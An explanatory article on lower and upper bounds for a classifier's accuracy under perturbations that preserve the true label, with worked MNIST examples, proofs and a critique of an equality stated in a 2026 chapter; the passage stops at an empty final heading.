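# Accuracy guarantees for classifiers under perturbations that preserve the true label

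## What does it mean for a perturbation to keep the label?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, X-rays into healthy and diseased, or scanned digits into 0 to 9. Its builders usually report its accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Test inputs tend to be clean, but in use, cameras blur images, sensors add noise, people mistype, and occasionally someone alters an input on purpose to make the classifier fail. High accuracy on clean inputs is by itself weak evidence of high accuracy on damaged ones.

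We can calculate a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy on perturbed inputs, without measuring that accuracy directly, from its accuracy on clean inputs and how often its output stays the same when an input is perturbed. The bound assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct class unchanged, or changes it only in a small, known share of cases. A handwritten 7 with a little noise is still a 7, but with more noise it can pass for a 1, and with even more it is no longer a digit.

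### The classifier, the true label and the perturbation

A classifier f assigns the class f(x) to an input x, whose correct class is Y(x). Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, define the true label function Y as the function that maps each x to its most probable class. Nobody can look up Y, so in practice we use human judgement instead. This substitute is imperfect because Y gives exactly one class for every input, whereas a person looking at a badly smeared digit may say "I don't know". Clean accuracy, written α, is the probability that f(x) = Y(x) when x is drawn from P, the distribution of unperturbed inputs.

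As a running example, let x be an image of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white digit images. Let x' be the same image after impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied this noise and fourteen other corruptions to the MNIST test images. A simple neural network they trained on clean digits scored 99.22% on the clean test set and 95.20% under impulse noise.

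A perturbation turns an input x into x', and is either a corruption or adversarial. A corruption does not depend on the classifier f. A perturbation kernel Q describes it by giving, for each x, a probability distribution Q(·|x) over perturbed versions x'. For impulse noise, drawing x' from Q(·|x) means picking at random which pixels of the 7 to overwrite. For an adversarial perturbation, an attacker searches a permitted set for an x' that makes f fail. This set is usually the ball B_r(x) of radius r, which contains every input within a distance r of x. The distance might be the number of pixels that differ, or the largest change to any one pixel.

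*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes the contrast as one between average-case and worst-case performance. A worst-case test discards information about how often perturbations fool a network, so the network that does better on it is not always the safer one. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives the example of a network for medical scans that no attacker can fool on 80% of the scans, but that ordinary equipment noise often fools on the other 20%. A hospital with no attackers would do better with a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

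### What to compare the new prediction with

Suppose f outputs 1 on the noisy image. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what one holds it against, and papers have used the word "robustness" for several different comparisons. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that this has produced claims that look contradictory and are not. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by the class with which they compare f(x'):

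- **Prediction change** compares f(x') with f(x). The perturbation succeeds if the output differs from what it was before, and the truth plays no part.
- **Corrupted instance** compares f(x') with Y(x). The job of the classifier is to recover the label of the original from a damaged copy.
- **Error region** compares f(x') with Y(x'). The name refers to the set of inputs on which f is wrong, into which the perturbation has to push x.

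When x is drawn from P and x' from the kernel Q(·|x), the instability δ is the probability that f(x') ≠ f(x), and stability is 1 − δ. Under the same sampling, corrupted-instance accuracy is the probability that f(x') = Y(x), and error-region accuracy is the probability that f(x') = Y(x'). Against an adversary who can choose any x' in the ball B_r(x), robust accuracy is the share of inputs x for which the classifier is correct at every such x'. Correct here means f(x') = Y(x), unless otherwise specified.

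Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make the three comparisons agree. Initial correctness means that f(x) = Y(x), so the classifier labels the original input correctly. "Truth proximity" means that Y(x') = Y(x) for every x' close to x, so the permitted perturbations preserve the label. If both hold, f(x), Y(x) and Y(x') are the same class, and the tester can use any of them. Truth proximity alone is enough for the corrupted-instance and error-region comparisons to agree, while initial correctness alone is enough for prediction change and corrupted instance.

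If the only classes are 7 and 1, we can list every case. In the table, the original image is always a 7, and "pass" means that f counts as robust to the perturbation under that comparison.

| True label of x' | f(x) at first | Prediction | f(x) → f(x') | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept (7) | right | kept | 7 → 7 | pass | pass | pass |
| kept (7) | right | changed | 7 → 1 | fail | fail | fail |
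| kept (7) | wrong | kept | 1 → 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| kept (7) | wrong | changed | 1 → 7 | fail | pass | pass |
| changed (1) | right | kept | 7 → 7 | pass | pass | fail |
| changed (1) | right | changed | 7 → 1 | fail | fail | pass |
| changed (1) | wrong | kept | 1 → 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| changed (1) | wrong | changed | 1 → 7 | fail | pass | fail |

The verdicts all agree only where both conditions hold. In the awkward case, noise has really turned the 7 into a 1, and f, which was right at first, now outputs 1. Anyone looking at the picture would agree with f, but corrupted-instance scoring counts its output as an error and gives full marks to a classifier that still outputs 7. That is fair for a machine that sorts post, because the letter has to go where the sender meant it to go, whatever the scanner did to the digit. It would be unfair for a spam filter. If a sender edits a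 message until it is no longer spam, the filter should let it through, so the right comparison is with Y(x').

With ten digits, f can also move from one wrong class to another. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score predictions against the original label and put each pair of clean and perturbed images into one of five states: retained correctness, harmful flip (right to wrong), correction (wrong to right), persistent error (the same wrong class twice) and changed error (two different wrong classes). Clean accuracy is then the share of pairs with retained correctness or a harmful flip, accuracy under perturbation is the share with retained correctness or a correction, and the instability δ is the share with a harmful flip, a correction or a changed error.

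The choice of comparison also determines whether a perfect classifier can fail. If f = Y everywhere, the error region is empty, so no perturbation can move an input into it. Under the other two comparisons, f fails whenever a perturbation changes the true label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case with parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits of the input is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an adversary who may flip a single bit therefore counts as defeating the true parity function on every input, even though the function never makes a mistake.

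A classifier can also look robust when it is not. Diochnos and colleagues show this for monotone conjunctions, functions that output 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the classifier has learned a list of 100, the correct 5 plus 95 unnecessary ones. On a random input, about half of the 100 bits are 0, so an adversary has to switch on about 50 bits to change the output. The prediction-change measure therefore rates the classifier as very robust. But the adversary can make it wrong by switching on only those of the 5 relevant bits that are off, because the true answer then becomes 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. This takes at most five flips on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. The textbook learning algorithm FIND-S produces overlong lists of this kind for a large set of true functions.

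Both teams conclude that the error region definition should be the default. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the output of f while a reference classifier puts x' in the same class as x. This definition includes label preservation, as determined by the reference classifier, so it doesn't have to be assumed about the perturbations.

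### Stability without accuracy

A classifier that outputs 3 for every image has zero instability, because neither noise nor an adversary can change its output at any radius. However, it classifies only about one digit in ten correctly.

Tibo and colleagues make this case a requirement. Their first postulate is that robustness is a separate property from accuracy, so a constant classifier always counts as maximally robust. They add that the postulate leaves open whether improving one reduces the other. Their second postulate is that robustness depends only on the classifier and the classification problem, not on the tool used to measure it. The success rate of a particular attack program is therefore only an estimate of robustness. If the program finds no x' that changes the output, the classifier may be stable, or the program may be weak.

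Wang and colleagues reject prediction change as an overall measure because a constant classifier never changes its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. They score predictions against Y(x) instead. This is reasonable for a single overall measure, since nobody would want to deploy a network that always gives the same output. The postulates of Tibo and colleagues are suited to calculating accuracy on perturbed data from separate quantities. Stability is useful for that calculation only if it does not already include accuracy.

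A classifier's accuracies with and without a perturbation only bound its instability, the share of predictions that the perturbation changes. On the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, Mu and Gilmer's digit network has an accuracy of 99.22%, or 78 mistakes, and impulse noise lowers this to 95.20%, or 480 mistakes. The noise must have changed at least 402 predictions, because there are 402 more mistakes. It could have changed as many as 558, if it happened to correct all 78 original mistakes and turned 480 correct predictions into wrong ones. The two accuracies are therefore compatible with any instability from 4.02% to 5.58%, and finding the actual value requires comparing the predictions pair by pair. Hendrycks and Dietterich built two benchmarks for much the same reason, and observed that the two track distinct concepts. ImageNet-C scores classifiers on corrupted photographs against the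 original label, while ImageNet-P counts how often the prediction flips along a sequence of slightly altered frames.

### Why testers reuse the old label

The three comparisons differ in the labels they require. Prediction change requires none, because it only checks whether f(x) and f(x') match. Corrupted instance requires Y(x), which comes with the data set. Error region requires Y(x'), and as Wang and colleagues note, testers usually do not have labels for perturbed points, so this measure typically cannot be computed.

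Testers could in principle pay people to label the perturbed images. ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions (15 types at five levels of severity) to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which makes 3.75 million pictures. For *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) collected 80,000 judgements from about 2,000 participants to measure how much visible change people tolerate before their recognition suffers. That covered only eight transformations of ImageNet photographs and one yes-or-no question, whether the picture shows a car. They found evidence that testers can reuse the resulting limits for other photographs from the same collection, but that a different collection needs a new experiment. On a scale where 0 is no visible change, people's accuracy held up under simulated frost to 0.84 on ImageNet but only to 0.61 on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10.

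Labeling perturbed points is harder when an adversary chooses them. Random corruptions yield a fixed set of images that someone could label once. An attack produces different points for each classifier, so labels collected for one test are of little use in the next, and a proof that f is correct throughout the ball B_r(x) would need the true label of every point in the ball. As Gourdeau and colleagues point out, the corrupted-instance definition needs only one label per ball. This is the label of x, which is already in the dataset.

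If a perturbation keeps the label, then Y(x') = Y(x), so scoring a classifier's answer on x' against the original label gives the same result as scoring it against a newly collected one. Tibo and colleagues note that work on adversarial perturbations and common corruptions usually assumes, without saying so, that the label is kept in every case. Some testers state this assumption and check it. Mu and Gilmer required that a person should still perceive the same digit after each corruption, and checked this by looking through the images themselves. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, names label preservation as a key assumption and has human annotators audit it.

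## If the label never changes, what do clean accuracy and stability imply?

Suppose a perturbation never changes the true label, so Y(x') = Y(x) for every image x and every noisy copy x' that the kernel Q can produce. Corrupted-instance accuracy and error-region accuracy then have the same value, α'. Clean accuracy α and instability δ restrict α' to a range but do not, in general, determine its exact value.

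Tibo and colleagues describe a way to make the assumption true by construction. They take any kernel, such as one that picks x' uniformly from a small ball around x, and condition it on Y(x') = Y(x). To sample from the conditioned kernel, a tester draws a noisy copy of x and redraws until the copy's true label matches the original's. This requires knowing Y(x') for every draw, so testers usually choose noise mild enough that they expect the label to stay the same.

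### The lower bound

Take the noisy 7 again. If f read the original as a 7 and its output stays the same on the noisy copy, then f reads the copy as a 7 too, and is right. So f can misread x' only if it was already wrong on x or if its prediction changed. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they overlap. Therefore

1 − α' ≤ (1 − α) + δ, which rearranges to α' ≥ α − δ.

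A classifier with α = 0.90 and δ = 0.05 gets at least 85% of the perturbed images right.

Tibo and colleagues prove a version of this that also subtracts the slack, and call the result "trivial but noteworthy". With zero slack, their bound is α − δ. Their proof shows why the accuracy after perturbation can be higher than the bound. It starts with the inputs that f classifies correctly, which have total probability α, and subtracts δ for the cases in which the prediction changes. It leaves out inputs that f classifies incorrectly at first and correctly after the perturbation. It also subtracts all of δ from α, although some of the changed predictions may be for inputs that f had already classified incorrectly.

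Here δ is the probability that an image's prediction changes when x' is drawn from Q(·|x), averaged over images x from P. An instability of 0.05 could mean that 5% of images change predicted class under every draw of the noise and the rest never do, or that every image has a 5% chance of changing. The bound is 0.85 in both cases.

The argument doesn't depend on Y(x'), so α − δ is a lower bound on corrupted-instance accuracy even if the noise changes labels. The assumption that labels don't change matters for measuring how often f is right about what the perturbed image now shows. If some labels change, that accuracy can be lower than α − δ by as much as the slack.

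### The upper bound

Each image now has three classes: the true label Y(x), the first prediction f(x) and the second prediction f(x'). The disagreement rate between two of these is the share of cases in which they differ. This rate is 1 − α for Y(x) and f(x), δ for f(x) and f(x'), and 1 − α' for Y(x) and f(x').

If two classes differ, a third class cannot equal both of them. So whenever two of the three differ, the remaining one differs from at least one of that pair. Each disagreement rate is therefore at most the sum of the other two, just as no side of a triangle is longer than the other two sides together. With 1 − α' as the long side, this is the lower bound again. With the other two rates in that place, it becomes

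1 − α ≤ δ + (1 − α') and δ ≤ (1 − α) + (1 − α').

Together these say that 1 − α' is at least the difference between 1 − α and δ, whichever of them is larger:

α' ≤ 1 − |(1 − α) − δ|.

If the noise changes fewer predictions than f gets wrong on clean images, it cannot correct every mistake. If it changes more, some of the changes must make correct predictions wrong. In the example the error rate is 0.10 and the instability is 0.05, so at least 5% of the perturbed images are misclassified, and α' lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The same triangle inequality, with δ as the unknown, gave the earlier range of 4.02% to 5.58% for the instability of Mu and Gilmer's digit network.

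As long as δ is no larger than α, the distance between the two bounds is twice the smaller of δ and 1 − α, so the bounds are equal if either is zero. A classifier that never changes its prediction has α' = α, or about one in ten for the network that always outputs 3. A classifier that is perfect on clean images has α' = 1 − δ, because every change of prediction is a new mistake. When neither δ nor 1 − α is zero, the range can be wide. With α = 0.90 and δ = 0.10, it runs from 0.80 to 1.00, so a perfect score on the perturbed images is still possible.

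### What the two rates leave open

We can easily build populations that reach either end of the range. Suppose f correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 digit images, and a perturbation changes 50 of its predictions. Suppose the 100 mistakes are all 7s with a bar through the stem, which f misclassifies with or without noise, and the 50 changed predictions are all on faint digits that f had classified correctly. Then f is right on 850 perturbed images.

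Suppose the 100 mistakes come from specks of dust on the scanner, and the perturbation is a slight blur that removes the specks from 50 of those images. If f then classifies these 50 correctly and the blur changes no other prediction, it is correct on 950 images.

With ten classes, a third possibility is that all 50 changes occur on images f had already misclassified, and each prediction moves from one wrong digit to another. Accuracy then stays at 0.90.

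The states that Wei and colleagues use put this into a formula. Let h, c and w be the shares of harmful flips, corrections and changed errors. Then δ = h + c + w and α' = α − h + c, and eliminating h gives

α' = α − δ + 2c + w.

The lower bound is exact when c and w are both zero, meaning every changed prediction was correct before the perturbation. Neither α nor δ measures how the changes divide between images that f originally classified correctly and those it misclassified.

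With only two classes, w is always zero, because a wrong prediction that changes must become correct. The only unknown is then c, the share of images that are both misclassified at first and unstable. If f misclassified exactly half of the unstable images, the noise corrects as many predictions as it spoils and accuracy is unchanged, while if f misclassified more than half, the noise raises accuracy.

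Liu gives one reason to expect some overlap between f's errors and its changes of prediction. For quantum classifiers that attach a probability to their prediction, Liu derives a perturbation size below which any input with a probability above a given level keeps its predicted class. Under such a perturbation, only low-confidence inputs can be unstable. If f is also wrong more often on low-confidence inputs, its errors and changes will coincide more often than by chance. That condition can fail, since a classifier can be wrong with great confidence, as with the barred 7s. This argument also doesn't give the amount of overlap for a particular classifier.

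### An exact formula, and when it is right

Liu nevertheless states an equality. Write A for clean accuracy, A∗ for stability (so A∗ = 1 − δ) and Ã for corrupted-instance accuracy. Theorem 17 in Liu's chapter assumes K classes that are equally common among the true labels and also equally common among the predictions, and concludes that

Ã = A∗(2A − 1) + (1 − A).

In the example this is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.86.

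For two classes, the formula is right if correctness and stability are independent, meaning that the noise is as likely to change a wrong prediction as a correct one. There are two ways for f to be right on x'. Either it was right on x and kept its prediction, or it was wrong on x and changed it. Under independence the probability of each combination is a product, so

α' = α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ,

which is Liu's formula with the terms in a different order. In the example, 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.

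Liu's chapter also contains a case where independence comes from the noise itself. Depolarisation noise replaces a quantum state, with probability p, by a completely random one. Liu finds that this changes a two-class classifier's accuracy to (1 − p)A + p/2. A classical counterpart would be a fault that, with probability p, replaces the prediction with a coin toss. Half of the tosses match the old prediction, so the prediction changes with probability δ = p/2. Substituting this into the independence formula gives Liu's expression. With A = 0.90 and p = 0.10, the accuracy is again 0.86. Independence is guaranteed because the toss doesn't depend on whether the original prediction was correct.

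Under most noise, whether a prediction changes is not independent of whether it was correct, and the theorem's conditions do not guarantee this independence. Suppose there are two classes of 500 images each, f classifies 450 of each class correctly, and the noise changes only 25 of those correct predictions in each class. The true labels and the predictions are both balanced, with α = 0.90 and δ = 0.05. But f is right on only 850 of the 1,000 perturbed images, while the theorem gives 860. Balanced classes do not imply independence, so the theorem as Liu states it is false even for two classes. It is true if independence is added as a condition, and the classes then need not be balanced.

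One of Liu's examples is consistent with the theorem but does not test this point. It compares two classifiers on data with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. The perturbation leaves the reliable feature alone and reverses the correlation between the weak features and the class. (Liu counts this as a perturbation that changes the true class, but accuracy here is measured against the original label.) A classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its accuracy. A classifier that averages the weak features may be far more accurate on clean data, but the perturbation changes every one of its predictions, so its accuracy drops from A to 1 − A. The formula fits both classifiers, but with two classes and a stability of exactly 0 or 1, it would fit whether or not independence held.

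### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the formula can fail even under independence. For example, suppose three equally common classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and f outputs the true label plus one (modulo 3) on every clean input and the true label plus two (modulo 3) on every perturbed input. The perturbation could be a small mark in the corner of each image, which doesn't change the digit.

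| True label | Prediction on clean input | Prediction on perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The labels and predictions are both balanced, as the theorem requires. The classifier is never right on clean inputs, so A = 0. Its prediction always changes, so A∗ = 0. It is never right on perturbed inputs either, so Ã = 0, but the formula gives 0 × (−1) + 1 = 1.

A less contrived failure is a classifier that picks one of ten digits at random each time it receives an image. Its accuracy is 0.1 on both clean and perturbed images. Its guesses for an image and the perturbed version agree one time in ten, so its stability is also 0.1, independent of whether the first guess is correct. Liu's formula gives a perturbed accuracy of 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 = 0.82.

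The mistake is in the second line of equation 122, in Appendix A of the chapter. Liu writes T for the true label, C for the clean prediction and C̃ for the perturbed one. The first line correctly expresses Ã as the average, over the K classes j, of P(C̃ = j | T = j). The next step is to split this probability according to what the classifier predicted at first. Done in full, the split is

P(C̃ = j | T = j) = Σₖ P(C = k | T = j) × P(C̃ = j | C = k, T = j).

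The first factors are weights that must add up to 1 over the K possible first predictions. Liu replaces the weight of the correct class, k = j, with A, which is valid if f is equally accurate on all classes. But Liu then gives each wrong class the weight 1 − A, which is the probability of all the wrong classes together, so the error probability is counted K − 1 times. This makes no difference for two classes, because there is only one wrong class. For ten classes and A = 0.90, the weights add up to 1.8, and for the three-class counterexample they add up to 2.

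The same line also drops T = j from the second factor. This introduces an unstated assumption into the proof, that the perturbed prediction is independent of the true label given the clean prediction. The three-class counterexample satisfies this assumption because its perturbed prediction is always the clean prediction plus one, so the overcounting alone causes the wrong answer.

The repair is to divide the error probability among the K − 1 wrong classes. If errors and flips both spread evenly over the classes, and correctness and stability are independent, the result is

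α' = α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ/(K − 1).

The last term is divided by K − 1 because a wrong prediction that changes can go to any of K − 1 other classes, only one of which is right. For ten classes, the example comes to 0.855 + 0.005/9 = 0.8556. The random guesser gets 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9/9 = 0.1, which is correct. For the three-class counterexample, the repaired formula gives 0.5, which is still wrong, because all of that classifier's errors go to a single class and so do all of its flips. The repaired formula assumes that errors and flips are spread evenly, so, like the original, it doesn't hold for every classifier.

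The correction hardly matters for a good classifier. It changes the estimate from 0.86 to 0.8556, while the bounds are ten points apart, so the assumption of independence matters far more than the number of classes. But the correction can change the conclusion for a weak classifier. Liu infers from the theorem that when accuracy is below one half, making the classifier more stable lowers its accuracy under perturbation. A classifier with a thousand classes and a clean accuracy of 0.45 is far better than chance. As its stability rises from 0.80 to 0.90, Liu's formula gives an accuracy under perturbation that falls from 0.47 to 0.46, with both figures above the clean accuracy. If errors and flips are evenly spread, the accuracy instead rises from 0.36 to about 0.41.

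In the repaired formula, higher stability lowers accuracy on perturbed data only when clean accuracy is below 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. Liu also claims that a more accurate classifier does worse on perturbed data when stability is below one half, but in the repaired formula the threshold there is also 1/K. With ten classes, the perturbation would have to change more than nine in ten predictions to bring stability below that threshold.

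Liu also applies the theorem to the "no free lunch" principle, which says that a classifier that does well on one distribution must do badly on some other. If the perturbation changes every prediction, the theorem gives an accuracy of 1 − A on the perturbed distribution. A perfect classifier's accuracy does drop to zero, whatever the number of classes, as the upper bound already shows. But a classifier that is always wrong on clean data need not become perfect, since the one in the three-class example has zero accuracy on both distributions.

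Another of Liu's applications does not need the theorem. It concerns a quantum classifier under depolarisation noise whose prediction comes from N repeated measurements, with a precision ζ. Liu has a guarantee that the stability exceeds 1 − 2exp(−2Nζ²), and uses the equality to show that accuracy under noise approaches clean accuracy exponentially fast as N grows. The plain lower bound is enough to show this, since it gives α' > A − 2exp(−2Nζ²) for any number of classes and without assuming independence. With A = 0.90, N = 1,000 and ζ = 0.05, the plain bound is 0.887 and Liu's expression gives 0.889.

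Equation 123 contains a smaller error, which reverses the sign of 2A − 1. Liu corrects the sign by the end of that proof but uses the reversed version in Theorem 18, which covers classifiers that output one class too often. Without that bias, Theorem 18 should reduce to Theorem 17, but for A = 0.90 and A∗ = 0.95 it gives an impossible accuracy of −0.66.

These errors are in the version dated 18 February 2026. Liu wrote the chapter for a Springer book, *Quantum Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists it in the contents. The book seems to have appeared in April 2026, the date of another of its chapters, *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Strategies* (Yocam, Rizi and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the book corrects the theorem. Readers who want to cite the equality from the book can first check the weights in the second line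 of the proof.

### The joint table

To find α' itself, one has to know how correctness before the perturbation goes together with correctness after it. This takes a table with four cells, which a tester fills by running f on each labelled image and on its perturbed copy and scoring both against the original label. Here are four such tables, one per row, for populations of 1,000 images that all have α = 0.90 and δ = 0.05:

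| Where the 50 changed predictions fall | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | α' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on correct predictions | 850 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Independently of correctness, two classes | 855 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 0.86 |
| Only on errors, none of them corrected | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Only on errors, all of them corrected | 900 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.95 |

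Adding the first and third counts and dividing by 1,000 gives α'. With more than two classes, the table does not determine δ, because "wrong both times" includes both images that stayed in the same wrong class and images that moved to a different wrong class. In the third row, the prediction changed for 50 of those 100 images.

The table can also help test whether correctness and stability are independent. Mu and Gilmer's digit network made 78 mistakes on 10,000 clean images and 480 under impulse noise. If correctness and stability were independent, with errors and flips spread evenly over the ten digits, the noise would have changed about 406 predictions, only about three of them on the 78 images initially misclassified. If comparing the clean and noisy predictions for each image showed that 30 or 40 of those 78 had changed, the noise would be changing predictions on misclassified images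 at a far higher rate than on the rest, although most of the changes would still be on images the network had initially classified correctly.

A tester who fills in the whole table on labelled data can compute α' directly and does not need the bounds. The bounds are useful when α comes from a labelled test set and δ from a separate, unlabelled sample of the same kind of images, because measuring δ takes no labels. Even then, the tester can estimate α' by labelling only the images whose predictions changed, since an image whose prediction stayed the same is right both times or wrong both times. In a sample of 1,000 images with δ = 0.05, that means labelling 50. If 30 of these were harmful flips, 8 were corrections and 12 were changes from one wrong class to another, the estimate would be α' = 0.90 − 0.030 + 0.008 = 0.878.

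## What is lost when some perturbations do change the label?

Heavy noise will occasionally turn a 7 into something that people read as a 1. To allow for such cases, Tibo and colleagues put a ceiling on how often they happen. In their Definition 5, a kernel Q is (P, ε)-label-preserving if

∫ Q({x' : Y(x') = Y(x)} | x) p(x) dx ≥ 1 − ε,

where p is the density of P. In other words, if we draw an image x from P and a noisy copy x' from Q(·|x), the true label stays the same with probability at least 1 − ε.

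Like δ, the slack ε is an average over images. It is also an upper bound, so a kernel that satisfies the definition with ε = 0.01 satisfies it with ε = 0.05 too.

An appendix to *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) bounds the slack ε using two sets. The first contains the inputs very close to a boundary between classes. The second contains the corruptions severe enough to change the label of some input outside the first set. A label can change only if the input is in the first set or the corruption is in the second, so ε is at most the sum of their probabilities. If 0.4% of images are near a boundary and 0.6% of corruptions are too severe, ε is at most 0.01.

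*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) defines a "margin rate" that gives another upper bound on the slack. For two classes, the margin rate at r is the share of inputs that have a point with the other label within distance r. If Q never moves an input as far as r, the slack cannot exceed this rate. The slack may be much smaller, because an image near the boundary counts fully toward the margin rate even if nearly all noise preserves its label.

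### The proof line by line

In Proposition 6, Tibo and colleagues state that if f has clean accuracy α and instability δ, and Q is (P, ε)-label-preserving, then the accuracy of f on perturbed data is at least α − ε − δ. They score f(x') against Y(x'), so accuracy on perturbed data here means error-region accuracy, written α_E below. α_E is the probability that x' is in A, the set of inputs that f classifies correctly. The proof has five steps.

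1. **α_E = ∫ Q(A|x) p(x) dx ≥ ∫_A Q(A|x) p(x) dx.** The second integral covers only the images that f classified correctly before the noise, so it leaves out corrections.
2. **≥ ∫_A Q(label kept and prediction kept | x) p(x) dx.** If x is in A and neither class changes, then f(x') = f(x) = Y(x) = Y(x'), so x' is in A too. This step leaves out the cases in which the label and the prediction both change to the same new class.
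3. **≥ ∫_A [1 − Q(label changed | x) − Q(prediction changed | x)] p(x) dx.** As in the argument without slack, this adds the probabilities of two events that may overlap. If both changes happen to the same noisy image, this step subtracts that case twice.
4. **= α − ∫_A Q(label changed | x) p(x) dx − ∫_A Q(prediction changed | x) p(x) dx.** This only splits the integral, using the fact that A has probability α.
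5. **≥ α − ε − δ.** The last step extends both integrals from A to all inputs, which can only make them larger.

Stopping at the fourth line gives a tighter bound. Write ε_A for the probability that f classifies x correctly and the noise then changes the label, and δ_A for the probability that f classifies x correctly and the noise then changes the prediction. The fourth line says that

α_E ≥ α − ε_A − δ_A.

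A change to an image that f had misclassified cannot cause a new mistake, so the guarantee does not need to subtract it. Suppose f classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the noise changes 20 predictions and 10 true labels. Proposition 6 guarantees 800 − 20 − 10 = 770 correct answers. If 8 of the changed predictions and 4 of the changed labels belong to the 200 images that f had misclassified, the tighter version, which subtracts only changes to the other 800, guarantees 800 − 12 − 6 = 782. A tester can find δ_A using the labels that come with the clean images, but finding ε_A requires knowing which noisy images changed class.

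### The range with slack

We can also get the proposition by putting the four classes in a row:

f(x') – f(x) – Y(x) – Y(x')

The predictions f(x') and f(x) differ with probability δ, f(x) differs from the true label Y(x) with probability 1 − α, and Y(x) differs from Y(x') with probability at most ε. If f(x') and Y(x') differ, at least one of these three pairs must differ. The error rate 1 − α_E is therefore at most δ + (1 − α) + ε, as Proposition 6 states. When ε = 0, Y(x) and Y(x') always match, and the lower bound on accuracy is again α − δ.

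The upper limit comes from the same four classes. No side of a quadrilateral is longer than the other three together, and likewise each of the four disagreement rates is at most the sum of the others. Taking 1 − α as the long side gives 1 − α ≤ δ + ε + (1 − α_E), so

α − δ − ε ≤ α_E ≤ α + δ + ε.

For α = 0.80, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the range is 0.77 to 0.83.

Both ends of the range are possible with the 1,000 images from before. The number of correct answers falls to 770 if the 20 changed predictions and the 10 changed labels all belong to different images and f had classified all 30 correctly, since each change then causes a mistake. The number rises to 830 if f had misclassified all 30 images and each change fixes a mistake. For example, the noise could correct 20 of the predictions, while the other 10 images are 7s that f classifies as 1s. If the noise erases enough of each 7 that its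 true label becomes 1, f still outputs 1 and is now correct.

Taking δ as the long side gives a second upper limit, α_E ≤ 2 − α − δ + ε. This limit is below 1 only if δ is greater than the original error rate, 1 − α, plus ε, in which case some of the prediction changes must be new mistakes. If ε is the exact rate of label changes rather than an upper bound, a third limit also holds, α_E ≤ 2 − α − ε + δ. For example, if a classifier is perfect on clean images and never changes its prediction, and the noise changes 10% of the labels, the classifier cannot be right on more than 90% of the noisy images.

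The lower bound, α − δ − ε, is useless once δ + ε reaches α, and the upper bound, α + δ + ε, is useless once δ + ε reaches 1 − α. With α = 0.80, the upper bound becomes useless when δ + ε reaches 0.20. When δ + ε reaches 0.70, the lower bound falls to 0.10, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits. The lower bound is also useless if nobody can put an upper limit on ε. For example, if the noise changed every label, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 0.99 and zero instability would be wrong on at least 99% of the noisy images.

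### Which scoring rule needs the slack

For corrupted-instance accuracy, written α_C here, the row of classes stops at Y(x), so the bound α − δ needs no slack.

If a perturbation changes the true label, a prediction that matches the original label may be wrong for the perturbed input but still count as correct. Suppose a perturbation redraws every 7 as a 1 and every 1 as a 7 but leaves faint traces of the original strokes, and f classifies the images by those traces. Its corrupted-instance accuracy could be 100%, although anyone looking at the pictures would say that every prediction is wrong.

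The two accuracies differ by at most ε, because f(x') can match exactly one of Y(x) and Y(x') only if the label has changed. A tester who has measured α_C therefore knows the error-region accuracy to within ε. Mu and Gilmer's digit network scored 95.20% under impulse noise against the original labels. If the noise changed the true labels of at most 0.5% of the digits, the network's error-region accuracy would be between 94.7% and 95.7%. This range is narrower than one calculated from α, δ and ε, because the tester has measured the score on the noisy images and only the labels are uncertain.

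A very high corrupted-instance accuracy can be a bad sign. If the noise changes exactly 5% of the labels and f matches the original label 99% of the time, f must be wrong about at least 4% of the noisy images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four perturbations of a photograph of a rose hip. The largest change to any pixel is 240/255 of the full range in all four. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth perturbation turns the picture into another class.

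A classifier that keeps its prediction under every perturbation of that size must misclassify the fourth picture. A limit small enough to exclude the fourth perturbation would also exclude the three harmless ones. For this reason, Muthukumar and colleagues say that robust accuracy, which uses the original label, measures stability rather than correctness.

### A perfect classifier gets a poor guarantee

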